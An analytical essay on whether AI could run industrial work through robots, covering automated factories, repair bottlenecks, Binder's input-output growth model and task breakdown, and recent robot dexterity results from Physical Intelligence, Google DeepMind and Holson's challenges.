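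*Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes workers who clean camera lenses under a microscope and others who load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. People also supervise and maintain the factory's machines, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. Machines could surely move phones to the packaging equipment, so some of these jobs may survive because automating them would save too little money, whereas the factory employs the lens cleaners for their precision.

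Xiaomi can convert a line to a new model in ten hours, which used to take a week. This weakens the objection that specialized production is limited to one design, at least when the next product is another phone. But the Foundation for American Innovation observes that the robots at both companies make highly repetitive motions, and that people have to reprogram them if the process changes.

The same limit appears across the industry. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing results come mostly from factories that make large numbers of very similar things. Companies with long, predictable production runs can recover the cost of redundant sensors and automatic inspection, but workshops with short runs rarely can.

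Fabco-Air, a Florida manufacturer of pneumatic parts, is an exception. Much of its output is custom work in small batches, yet by 2023 it had been running machines unattended for 18 years, according to Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). Workers set up and test the machines during the day, then leave them to run all night and all weekend. In the early years, a machine that stopped would phone an employee, who had to drive in to restart it. Operators now check an app to decide whether the trip is worthwhile. Fabco-Air needs people on site for fewer hours, but it still depends on them to prepare every run.

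### Who installs and repairs the machines

Timothy B. Lee's complaint about specialized machines applies to all these factories. Somebody has to install the equipment, change it when the product changes and fix it when it breaks. Software can predict some failures, but Singh reports that most such efforts are still pilots or narrow applications. Many systems can display a warning but cannot act on the equipment, so a person has to be on duty to respond.

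Drexler considers assembling unique parts into new production systems one of the hardest tasks to automate, but also one of the least important, because it happens rarely. If a crew spends a month installing a production line that then runs for ten years, the crew's wages add very little to the cost of each product. He adds in a footnote that mass-producing the production machines themselves would rely on human labor when needed.

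This is a good answer to the growth test, at least at first, since former machine operators could retrain as installers.

But installation is rare only when the economy grows slowly. If machines last 20 years, a country that keeps the same number of them replaces 5 percent each year. To double its stock in a year, it must install as many machines as it already has, plus the replacements, which is 21 times as much work as replacement alone. Once everyone available is installing machines, they can add only a fixed number a year unless the labor per machine falls. To keep doubling the stock every year, that labor would have to halve every year.

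Drexler suggests ways to reduce it. Factories could mass-produce the production machines, and engineers could design equipment for easy installation, such as solar panels that a machine sets in place or wind turbines that smart cranes help assemble. These savings could support a long period of rapid growth, but it is much less clear whether they could keep up with yearly doubling.

The reply fails the self-sufficiency test because even rare repairs would need a person. Drexler is writing about what people could achieve with AI's help, so he isn't trying to meet this test. Edwards, who says one person can supervise 50 or more robots, also expects human involvement to shrink but never reach zero.

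The break-even rule explains why more specialized machines would not easily close the gap. A machine built to replace one kind of bearing might be needed only twice in a decade, so it would never recover its set-up cost. Designers could help by building many machines from the same replaceable modules, which one type of machine could then swap. But bent frames, leaking pipes and unforeseen faults would remain. Binder, who breaks physical work down by task, also treats installation, maintenance and repair as the crucial jobs. The realistic choices for these jobs are a person or a general-purpose robot. The robot would need to handle unfamiliar parts in awkward places, but it would not necessarily need a human shape.

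## The case that capable AI could use many kinds of robot body

Binder agrees that repair is hard to automate, but repair is a small part of what an industrial economy does. In an argument published in July 2026, he goes through the economy's work and asks what kind of body, if any, each part needs. He concludes that if AGI arrived, not knowing which robots to build would delay rapid growth only a little.

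He accepts that the world has far too few robots to replace its workers, and that building enough would take several years. He asks how much the lack of good designs would add to that time. He expects engineers to find good designs during those same years, with AGI operators reporting what goes wrong and helping to design better machines.

### From remote work to operating machines

People can already perform surgery, drive vehicles and run factory equipment from another room. Binder reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could do these jobs too, if somebody gave it the same controls.

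A narrower definition of AGI could cover programming and paperwork but not operating machines. Binder accepts that such a system could exist but doesn't expect one. Remote work includes jobs like mechanical engineering and animation, which take spatial reasoning and a good sense of how things move. A person with those skills can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and Binder expects an AI to learn at least as fast.

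Language models can already watch a scene and choose a robot arm's next action. They can also fly drones and design parts for 3D printers. They are too slow to correct a slipping grip, but Binder replies that most hand movements are short. A grasp or a small adjustment takes a second or two, so vast numbers of them can be tried on a fleet of arms or in a simulator, and the ones that work can be kept.

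This seems right for picking up a bolt, but less so for repairs whose results take time to appear, such as a seal that starts to leak a week later. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that simulators don't yet reproduce real physics well enough to teach many kinds of handling. They thought AI could help fix this long before AGI, because improving a simulator mostly takes programming and physics.

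Skilled workers also know things that nobody has written down. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Binder answers that remote jobs depend on unwritten knowledge too, so an AI that couldn't pick it up wouldn't be AGI. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these jobs because it would be profitable. If they don't, she thinks a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

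Binder's answer works for the growth test, since the Taiwanese workers would still be there to teach the AI. Under the self-sufficiency test, the AI would need to have learned everything important before the people were gone, or be able to rediscover it before the chips wore out.

### What an economy that builds only itself would need

Binder leaves out waiters, doctors and babysitters, who are common examples in arguments about automation, because a country doesn't need them to build more factories. He also leaves out scientific research, arguing that production can expand without new discoveries once the designs exist.

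To find out which work remains, he uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), sets up the calculation. Leaving out trade and household consumption, it comes down to one equation:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment. B is the amount of machinery and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new machinery and buildings the economy needs to grow at rate g. Binder then adds inputs to each industry to replace its workers, with computing for all of them and robot bodies for those who do physical work.

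The solution with the highest g also gives the mix of industries needed for the fastest growth, and that mix looks very different from today's.

| Industry | Share today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

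These six industries grow from about a tenth of the economy to more than three-fifths. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would change a lot. Still, such an economy would need far more welders and machinists, or machines that do their jobs, than waiters.

Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of the total. Binder got that figure by assuming that humanoids costing $30,000 each would do all the physical work. He chose humanoids to get a "conservative lower bound" on growth, not to forecast that they will take over. A capable enough humanoid could clearly replace a person, and any better machine would only increase growth. He says humanoids are probably not the most efficient choice, and that a delivery business would do better with self-driving vehicles than with humanoid drivers. Since robots are such a small part of the economy, robots with a mix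 of bodies could cost a good deal more than $30,000 each without changing the result much.

### Sorting the work by what it requires

Binder then identified the occupations that the self-building economy would need, using O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into detailed work activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

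More than half of the tasks turned out to be unnecessary or possible to do remotely. The remote ones are mostly the routine data collection, paperwork and coordination that keep a plant running. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8 percent are perceptual, such as reading a gauge or measuring a part. The remaining 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity.

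He then split the manual third of all labor by occupation. Factory jobs account for about half of it, outdoor field work for 32 percent, and maintenance and repair for 18 percent. Multiplying these shares by 33 percent gives each group's share of all labor.

| Kind of work | Approximate share of all labor | What Binder would use |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary or remote | 53% | Software, or nothing |
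| Operating machines | 6% | The same machines, with sensors and AI control |
| Perception | 8% | Fixed instruments, drones and four-legged robots |
| Manual work in factories | 16.5% | Industrial arms, simple manipulators, conveyors and wheeled robots |
| Manual work in the field | 10.5% | Construction machines with arms and changeable tools |
| Maintenance and repair | 6% | Somewhat-humanoid robots |

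By this count, a humanlike body is the natural choice for only about one-seventeenth of the work. Binder acknowledges that the boundaries are rough. Factory workers spend some time fixing machines, and much of mechanics' work is routine servicing that simpler robots could handle.

### Bodies for vehicles, factories and building sites

For the 6 percent of work that consists of operating machines, the machine already serves as the robot's body. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell haul trucks that drive themselves around mines, and Built Robotics runs excavators and pile-drivers without operators. These systems work only under limited conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has to map each new city and adapt its software before starting service there. Binder expects this preparation to become unnecessary once the software is as intelligent as a human driver.

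Factories are the easiest place for robots to do manual work, because engineers control the building and can remove much of the variation. Binder would keep today's industrial arms but have an AI control them. The AI could work out the process itself, which would save most of the engineering that now makes arms expensive to install. He thinks a process that runs correctly 99.9 percent of the time is good enough if the AI notices the failures and directs the arms to deal with them. Quick recovery from faults would help Drexler's long chains of specialized devices at least as much as it would help general-purpose robots.

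Much of the delicate work in a factory doesn't require a dexterous hand. Automatic screwdrivers can detect a crooked screw from the resistance as it turns, and ultrasonic welders can join wires. People mostly load these machines and position the parts, which a fairly crude gripper could do. Binder also points out that engineers can mount a tool directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to hold it and pull its trigger. He compares this to AI programming agents, which write code without typing on a keyboard.

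He would use conveyors and wheeled robots to carry things between stations. Amazon already has more than a million wheeled robots. The main exception is wiring. Machines can cut, strip and tape cables, but no machine lays out a complete set for a car, because cables have no fixed shape and almost every set is different.

Binder's account of field work is much rougher, even though construction is the largest industry in the table of the growing economy. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already do the heaviest work, but people still join pipes in trenches, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt hanging beams. Binder suggests a small demolition robot with changeable tools for the groundwork, and a boom lift with arms in place of the workers' basket for work at height. Drones would watch the site.

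Nobody sells these construction robots today. Binder says this is because a general construction machine would stand idle without a controller smart enough to run it. This is plausible, and some of the parts exist, including autonomous trenching machines and self-propelled pipe welders. But robot arms that can withstand years of mud and rain would need a lot of ordinary engineering, and a sketch can't show how long that would take.

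### Why repair favors a humanlike body

The drop-in argument fits repair work well, because the worker often has to reach the fault through a hatch or up a ladder, then work around whatever is already built there. Binder thinks "somewhat-humanoid" bodies could do most installation, maintenance and repair. Diagnosing the fault is much of what makes repair hard for machines today, but AGI would by definition be good at diagnosis, so the remaining question is whether the body can reach the fault and do the repair.

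Binder saw slow, clumsy housework in demonstrations of humanoids, and nothing that took much force. He attributes this partly to the market, since safety matters more than strength in a home robot. Industrial humanoids are stronger. According to specifications quoted in Maintenance World (2026), Boston Dynamics' Atlas can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 kilograms continuously, and can work at temperatures from −20°C to 40°C. The magazine concludes that its strength, reach and tolerance of the environment already suit many maintenance conditions. However, the specifications don't show whether Atlas can free a rusted bolt or how often it will need repairs.

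Even here, the robot's body doesn't have to be very humanlike. A person braced against a solid object can push about three times as hard as one standing free. A robot could get the same advantage by clipping itself to the equipment or clamping onto a heavy wheeled weight brought by another machine. Binder is least confident about stiff cables and work that people do by feel, such as reaching behind a panel for an unseen connector.

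Cotra also expects general-purpose robots to take over the hardest physical work. In her conversation with Lee, she describes self-driving cars as partway to being general-purpose robots. They can handle a much wider range of situations than an old factory robot, but they can only drive, and they often rely on special components such as route planners.

Cotra's and Binder's views are closer than they appear, although Cotra seems to give general-purpose robots a larger role than Binder's 6 percent. Binder's excavators and factory arms would be specialized, but a very general AI would control them. If Cotra is right that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, much of the generality she expects could be in the software, and the same model might run both a boom lift and a two-armed repair robot.

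### Redesigning equipment so that machines can repair it

The need for humanlike bodies also depends on how people design equipment. Binder argues that production requires so much dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. He describes several ways to reduce the repair and installation work that robots would have to do on site.

Prefabrication is one way to make construction work easier for robots. Instead of sending electricians to wire a power room inside a new building, a company can assemble and test the whole room in a factory, then ship it and set it in place. The room still needs wiring, but a factory robot is more likely to be able to do it at a workbench, where the parts are easier to reach.

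Repair by replacement does the same for maintenance. A robot replaces the failed module with a new one, and the old one is repaired elsewhere or scrapped. Airlines and data centers already repair equipment by replacing modules. But modules may not be enough by themselves, since an engineer still has to swap the part at Nscale's data centers.

New equipment could make the swap itself easier. Locating pins can guide a module into position, so the robot doesn't have to line it up by feel. Connectors can be shaped so that a machine can push them together, like those remotely operated vehicles use on the seabed. If designers lay out cable runs within a robot's reach, nobody has to thread wires through a narrow pipe. Lee's bigger knobs would serve the same purpose.

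A plant without people could also drop many of the features that protect them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that US workplace safety guidelines call for fences around industrial robots, slower movement near people and cutting the power during maintenance. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists removing equipment and services that exist only for human workers as one way an automated economy could grow faster. Removing that equipment would also give repair robots more room.

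If these changes moved half of all installation and repair into workshops, the share of labor that calls for a humanlike body would fall from about 6 percent to 3 percent. (Half is only an illustration, since Binder doesn't estimate how far the share would fall.) But redesign does little for a power station built in 1985. Its owners could replace the worst equipment instead of repairing it, keep a few human workers, or buy humanoids to use until the plant closes.

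Swapping modules also moves some of the difficulty to the factories that make them, which have machines of their own that break down. Swapping makes sense in a growing economy with good supply lines, but a machine economy that had just lost its human workers would need a large stock of spare modules or working factories for every kind of module.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

O*NET does not sort tasks by the kind of robot that could do them, so Binder created the five categories and decided where each activity belongs. A well-known study used O*NET to estimate how many jobs people could do from home, and Epoch AI similarly notes that the database contains a great deal of information about occupations but doesn't directly show this number.

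Binder's weights may also understate the manual work. As he describes the method, he weights by the number of workers and the fraction of their tasks that are manual, rather than by hours. An electrician's job, for example, might have ten listed activities. Seven of them, such as reading plans and ordering parts, take a total of one hour a day, while the other three are manual work in a crawl space and take seven hours. That job is 30 percent manual by number of activities but nearly 90 percent manual by hours.

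If manual work were actually 60 percent of labor across the whole economy and the split within it stayed the same, maintenance and repair would rise from 6 percent of labor to about 11 percent. This would not much weaken the case for many kinds of body, since the work for factory arms and construction machines would grow in the same proportion. But it would require more robots and weaken the claim that most of the work needs no body.

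Some of the remote work may also be hard to separate from the manual work. A mechanic often finds a fault by loosening a part and watching what happens. An AI could do the thinking from a data center, but only if a robot were on site to loosen the part.

The evidence is thinnest for field work and repair, which together make up half of the manual third. Binder says a rigorous study of construction would grade each task as already demonstrated, plausibly automatable or truly hard, then look for building methods that avoid the hard ones. He hasn't done this, and relies instead on the general observation that the work is coarse and the pieces are large. He also says repair tasks are hard to go through one by one because each covers so many different situations. The reader who raised the problem with simulators thought a task-by-task breakdown would be very valuable for showing what current robots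 could already do with better control.

Companies also have to choose which of the possible bodies to build. Another online commenter, who thinks current AI is already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labor, lists the choice of robot models among the remaining engineering problems. The commenter thinks it probably makes sense for the industry to wait another year or two, because robots are too expensive without mass production and a company that commits to a design today may regret it when better AI makes a different body more useful. If many companies waited, there could be plenty of promising prototypes but few production lines when AGI is developed.

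### If AGI cannot control robots

All of this assumes that an AI able to do remote work could also control robots. If "all remote work" includes steering a robot from a distance, AGI can control robots by definition, but a skeptic can reply that AGI in this sense is much further away than people think. If the definition leaves robot control out, AGI may arrive sooner, but it could be excellent at engineering and still very bad at using a wrench. Binder expects the two abilities to arrive together, on the grounds that they draw on the same skills. This is a reasonable guess, but the task percentages aren't evidence for it.

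The rest of his series doesn't provide it either. When a commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might hold growth back, Binder explained that in his figures he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already complete. The blogger behind Second Thoughts shares his expectation. Asked whether highly capable robots would follow within a few years of AI that can handle most knowledge work, the blogger called the claim an intuition, based partly on recent progress in robot software.

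Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair with regard to robots. Binder makes a good case that no known law of physics or shortage of mechanical ideas ties most industrial work to the human body. The likelihood of an explosion depends mostly on when AI learns to control machines well and how many of Binder's proposed robot bodies work outside a demonstration.

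Some skeptics think robot bodies would fall short even with good control. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* lists weaknesses of electric motors that software can't fix, including low turning force for their weight and poor performance at small sizes. In an online debate about AGI, one participant argued that if existing robots lacked only intelligence, companies would already be hiring people to operate them remotely. Plenty of intelligent people would gladly do this for a dollar an hour, the participant said, yet hardly anyone hires them.

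Binder considers remote operation too clumsy to settle this. An operator in a headset can barely feel what the robot is touching, so the results show only the minimum the body can do, and its limit could be far higher. But the objection is still partly right, because an AI would have to work through the same sensors and motors. Better software could use them more skillfully than a human operator, but it couldn't feel a cable through a gripper that had no sense of touch.

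## Whether control or hardware holds robots back

When Cotra and Lee discuss why today's humanoids aren't very useful, Cotra asks whether they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". The answer largely determines how long AI would still need human physical labor after AGI. If the problem is control, an AI that can control robots well would make existing ones useful about as fast as their owners could install the software, and factories already have millions of industrial arms. If the problem is the bodies, even a very capable AI would have to wait for better hands, joints and batteries. AI could speed up the design work, but it would still take time to test how well parts such as finger joints hold up over a year of use.

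Cotra leans toward thinking that control holds robots back, as she thinks it did self-driving cars. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI became clever enough to run a self-sufficient economy within ten years, but he expects it to lack suitable bodies when it does.

Control and hardware are hard to separate because control depends on sensors. A gripper with no sense of touch has a hardware problem, but if a camera and better software can make up for the missing touch, the fingers don't need to change. Much of the disagreement is about how often that will work.

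### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*, judging each by the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. Their five-level scale starts with early research, where robots have shown only fragments of a task. At the second level, significant limits in the lab, robots have shown the separate skills, but only under severe constraints. At the third, validated in the lab, they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings. Pilot deployment means real work in a limited area, and production deployment means commercial work that meets the industry's standards for safety and quality.

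| Task | Level | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Inserted four kinds of rigid connector every time, at 27 seconds each | Working inside a cramped case with flexible cables |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioned one type of plank | Tools, screws and brackets (a person did all the screwing) |
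| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | Turned a key, about five times slower than a person | Unfamiliar locks and keys |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, jeans and similar items with 75% | Commercial work with the full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Success on the first try |

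Only warehouse picking and underwater navigation reached production deployment. Moving around requires less precision than handling objects, since a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed would do as much as a person does in 6 hours and 40 minutes, while one working at a tenth would do only two hours' worth. Some tasks were even slower. One robot took about twenty times as long as a person to turn a T-shirt right side out and fold it.

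The main obstacle was that skills learned in one situation didn't transfer to others. The robot with the key, for example, lined it up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70 percent of the time. On a messier version of the task, it succeeded 40 percent of the time with 3,000 demonstrations.

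When a robot can't transfer a skill from one object to similar ones, the problem is mostly control. A robot that can turn one key is physically able to turn most others, so if it fails with those, it lacks the knowledge to handle them.

But some failures came from the hardware. Engineers had to put special handles on the last plank of the shelf so that the robot could grasp it. A cleaning robot built by Loki Robotics could carry a trash bag out of a building but couldn't close the bag because it had only one arm, a problem that more intelligence wouldn't have fixed.

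### The same body with better software

The cleanest way to separate the effects of control and hardware is to change the software on the same robot. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, did this almost by accident when it tried a set of challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson.

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which Holson posted in September 2025, lists 15 household tasks for robots, such as spreading peanut butter, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Holson asked for an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot doing the task autonomously in no more than ten times the time he took. Wheeled robots could enter. He thought the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half to achieve, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

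Physical Intelligence started from a model already trained on a wide range of robot data and collected under nine hours of extra data for most tasks. Its robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also describes a comparison with an ordinary model of images and text, which the company fine-tuned without the earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way through on average, against 72 percent for the main model. Holson's tasks were just as hard for the grippers with either model, so the improvement had to come from control.

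Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. These hardware limits are fairly easy to fix. The company plans to fix the gripper in its next version, and the robot peeled the orange when somebody gave it a metal tool, which was against the rules.

A 52 percent success rate is also far too low for paid work. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take ten times as much data. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He is still somewhat cautious because Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

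Physical Intelligence made more progress on transfer in April 2026 with its π0.7 model. The company asked a robot running the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several rounds of coaching, the company used the person's instructions to train a second model to instruct the robot, which could then do the job without a human coach (Physical Intelligence, *π0.7*, 2026).

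A general AI system might act as the coach from the start, which is roughly what Cotra and Binder expect. Anthropic has tested something similar by having its Claude models supervise a policy, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The strongest supervisors helped with tasks the policy couldn't do alone. Supervision made results slightly worse on tasks it could already do, although much less so with the newest models. If this continues, smarter general models should help robots most with unfamiliar work, where transfer matters most.

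But companies still have to teach their robots each job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers and described how its partners improve them. The partners collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions a robot at a company called Almond that learned in just four days to smooth the edges of spacers for robots of the same model. Four days of human attention is still a lot for one small step when a factory has thousands.

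### Simple grippers and humanlike hands

Whether control or hardware holds robots back is hardest to settle for hands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model meant to control a robot "from feet to fingertips". The company's own results were much better for the lower body than for the fingers.

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the Apollo humanoid, using multi-fingered hands, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. It tied a trash bag in 44 percent of attempts, closed a ziplock bag in 40 percent and used a dustpan in 32 percent. A pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers did better, succeeding 74 percent of the time on general picking and placing and almost 90 percent on precise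 insertion.

eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* concludes that extra degrees of freedom, meaning more joints that can move independently, made the fine work worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the grippers weren't trying to close ziplock bags. The two light bulb results are more informative because they involve the same hand. A hand that can unscrew a bulb can evidently hold and turn one. Screwing it in also requires the robot to line up the threads and notice when they catch, so better sensing and control might close much of the gap without stronger fingers.

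The next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that across more than 200 tasks it raised success rates by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, depending on the task, but speed by only 20 to 30 percent. A robot that takes five times as long as a person would still take four times as long after becoming 25 percent faster. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked out metal brackets and put them in order with 96 percent success, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or how long they took.

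Holson's second set of challenges should test a robot's body better than his first. None of the first tasks required quick movement, so a slow robot with a good camera could do well. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson now asks robots to catch a thrown egg, drive a nail flush with the wood, throw a yo-yo and sort a poker hand while holding the cards. Other tasks, such as putting a fitted sheet on a bed, require reach and strength. The duvet cover may be the hardest task, and Holson allows 46 minutes and any number of robots for it. Figure's Helix 2.5 made beds in unfamiliar homes, but with only pillows and a blanket, whereas Holson wants both sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

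He describes today's robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". When Binder wrote about the second set in July 2026, no robot had completed it. A month later, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids at a sporting event had broken sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails. Their motors were powerful enough to swing a hammer, but hammering also takes a firm grip, good aim and a hand that can withstand the shock, and any of the three could have been the problem.

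### Brooks's argument from touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks developers are training humanoids on the wrong data. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, disputes the idea that a robot can learn to use its hands by watching enough video of people using theirs, which Figure and Tesla were both betting on at the time.

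Supporters of the idea point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data beat decades of careful engineering. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had first worked out how to present the data. Speech systems usually learn from sound that has been cut into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and split into frequency bands, with methods that grew out of telephone research. Image systems keep neighboring pixels together, and language models start from pieces of words.

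People have recorded, sent and replayed sounds and pictures for more than a century, but there is no established way to do the same with what a hand feels. A video of someone tightening a bolt leaves out how hard they pushed and when they felt the thread catch.

Brooks then argues that this missing information is essential. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense how hard they are pulling. In one example, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops matches, fumbles to turn one around and takes four times as long.

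He also doubts that developers are training robots to learn the right thing. Most systems learn to go directly from what the sensors report to the next movement. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. (His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.)

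Later results have weakened part of Brooks's case. He quotes a list of limits that Holson, his colleague at that company, had drawn up for robots trained from demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control over individual fingers, no touch, and a precision of only one to three centimeters. Holson designed his challenges to require progress on these limits, and he expected the key and peanut butter tasks to need force sensing. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. The wrist cameras are close enough to show rubber fingertips bending and bread flattening under a knife, and the model estimates the force from those images. Holson now says he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do.

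This weakens Brooks's claim that video can't contain enough information. It doesn't refute him, since the robots still failed about half the time and he was writing about dexterity good enough to sell. Clara Collier mentions a related reply in the conversation between Cotra and Lee. Self-driving cars add radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Robot hands could likewise combine crude pressure sensors with other kinds of sensors.

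Binder replies that people can do a great deal with hands as bad as a robot's. Many people who have lost an arm use a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open and close when the wearer pulls a cable. The hook gives them practically no sense of touch, yet people farm, weld and work in construction with one. People with numb fingertips grip harder and fumble quick movements, but they can pick up a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. Binder asks doubters to consider how many jobs they could do slowly in mittens.

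Brooks's match test fits this reply rather well. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and she took four times as long, which is within the range Rivière and Denain found for robots. If a missing sense of touch made robots four times slower at everything, the economy would need more robots rather than human hands.

But none of these people has a robot's body. The woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in all her muscles. Someone with a split hook still has a human shoulder, which can feel the pull of the cable. Binder also says no motor yet combines strength, precision and give as well as a human arm does. So the examples are good evidence that fingers matter less than Brooks thinks, but much weaker evidence about arms.

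They also rely on sight. A welder with a hook can usually see the weld, but a mechanic reaching behind a pump for an unseen bolt has to rely on touch. A robot could push a small camera into the gap, as surgeons do, but oil, darkness or the robot's own fingers might block the view. Brooks's argument is strongest for repairs like this, which are a small share of work but a serious obstacle to passing the self-sufficiency test.

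### A human mind in a robot body

Teleoperation is a more direct test, because a person who already knows how to do the job controls the robot. If the operator succeeds, the robot's body is capable of the job, but a failure may only mean that the controls are clumsy.

Binder notes that the recordings developers use to train their models show robots succeeding at a fairly wide range of household and tabletop jobs, mostly with grippers much simpler than human hands. The recordings contain little tool use or forceful work. It is unclear from them whether the robots can't do such work or researchers haven't been interested in it.

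π0.7 provides a rare measured comparison between an AI and human operators. Physical Intelligence had collected demonstrations of laundry folding on a small two-armed robot. It then asked the model to fold laundry with a pair of large industrial arms, for which it had no folding data at all. These arms are heavy and awkward to steer, and their grippers aren't very precise. The company gave the same task to the expert operators who had recorded the original demonstrations. They had an average of 375 hours of practice at teleoperation, but none at folding with the bigger arms. The model succeeded as often as they did.

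So for this job, an AI had already matched experienced operators controlling the same robot. The arms could evidently fold a shirt, and any further improvement would have to come from practice, a better interface or better arms. But the operators were on their first attempts, and people usually get much better with practice. Physical Intelligence also compared success rates rather than shirts folded per hour, the figure an employer would want.

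Skeptics who blame the bodies ask why companies don't already hire people to steer robots for a dollar an hour. Whether this would make sense depends on speed and the price of the robot as well as on wages. Let the operator cost o an hour and the robot k an hour, and suppose a job takes m times as long through the robot as by hand. If a worker on the spot costs w an hour, teleoperation is cheaper only when

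$$m(o + k) < w$$

In RethinkX's deliberately expensive case, a humanoid costs $10 an hour. Even with an operator paid $1 an hour, a job that takes four times as long through the robot would cost $44 for each hour a local worker would need. A local worker at $30 an hour would be cheaper, although the robot could do the job perfectly well. If the job took only twice as long, the robot would be cheaper, at $22.

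The argument is stronger against cheap robots. At $3 an hour, the same slow robot would bring the cost down to $16, so an employer who still didn't want it would presumably doubt what it could do or how long it would last. The cheapest humanoids are also small and fairly weak, so the employer may well be right to doubt them.

Several things besides the robot's body could make m large. Operators can't feel what the robot touches, and Holson says they struggle to do much more with its fingers than open and close them. Distance adds a delay, so an operator who sees a glass slip may react too late to catch it. An AI would avoid this delay if it ran inside the robot, but not if it ran in a distant data center. Some of Physical Intelligence's partners had network problems when they controlled their robots through the cloud.

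Companies use teleoperation when a robot gets stuck. Loki's cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and people took over remotely in many of the unusual cases. The operator supplies only the judgment that the software lacks, so one person could in principle look after several robots. These takeovers are also decent evidence that the robot's body could handle many of the situations that its software could not.

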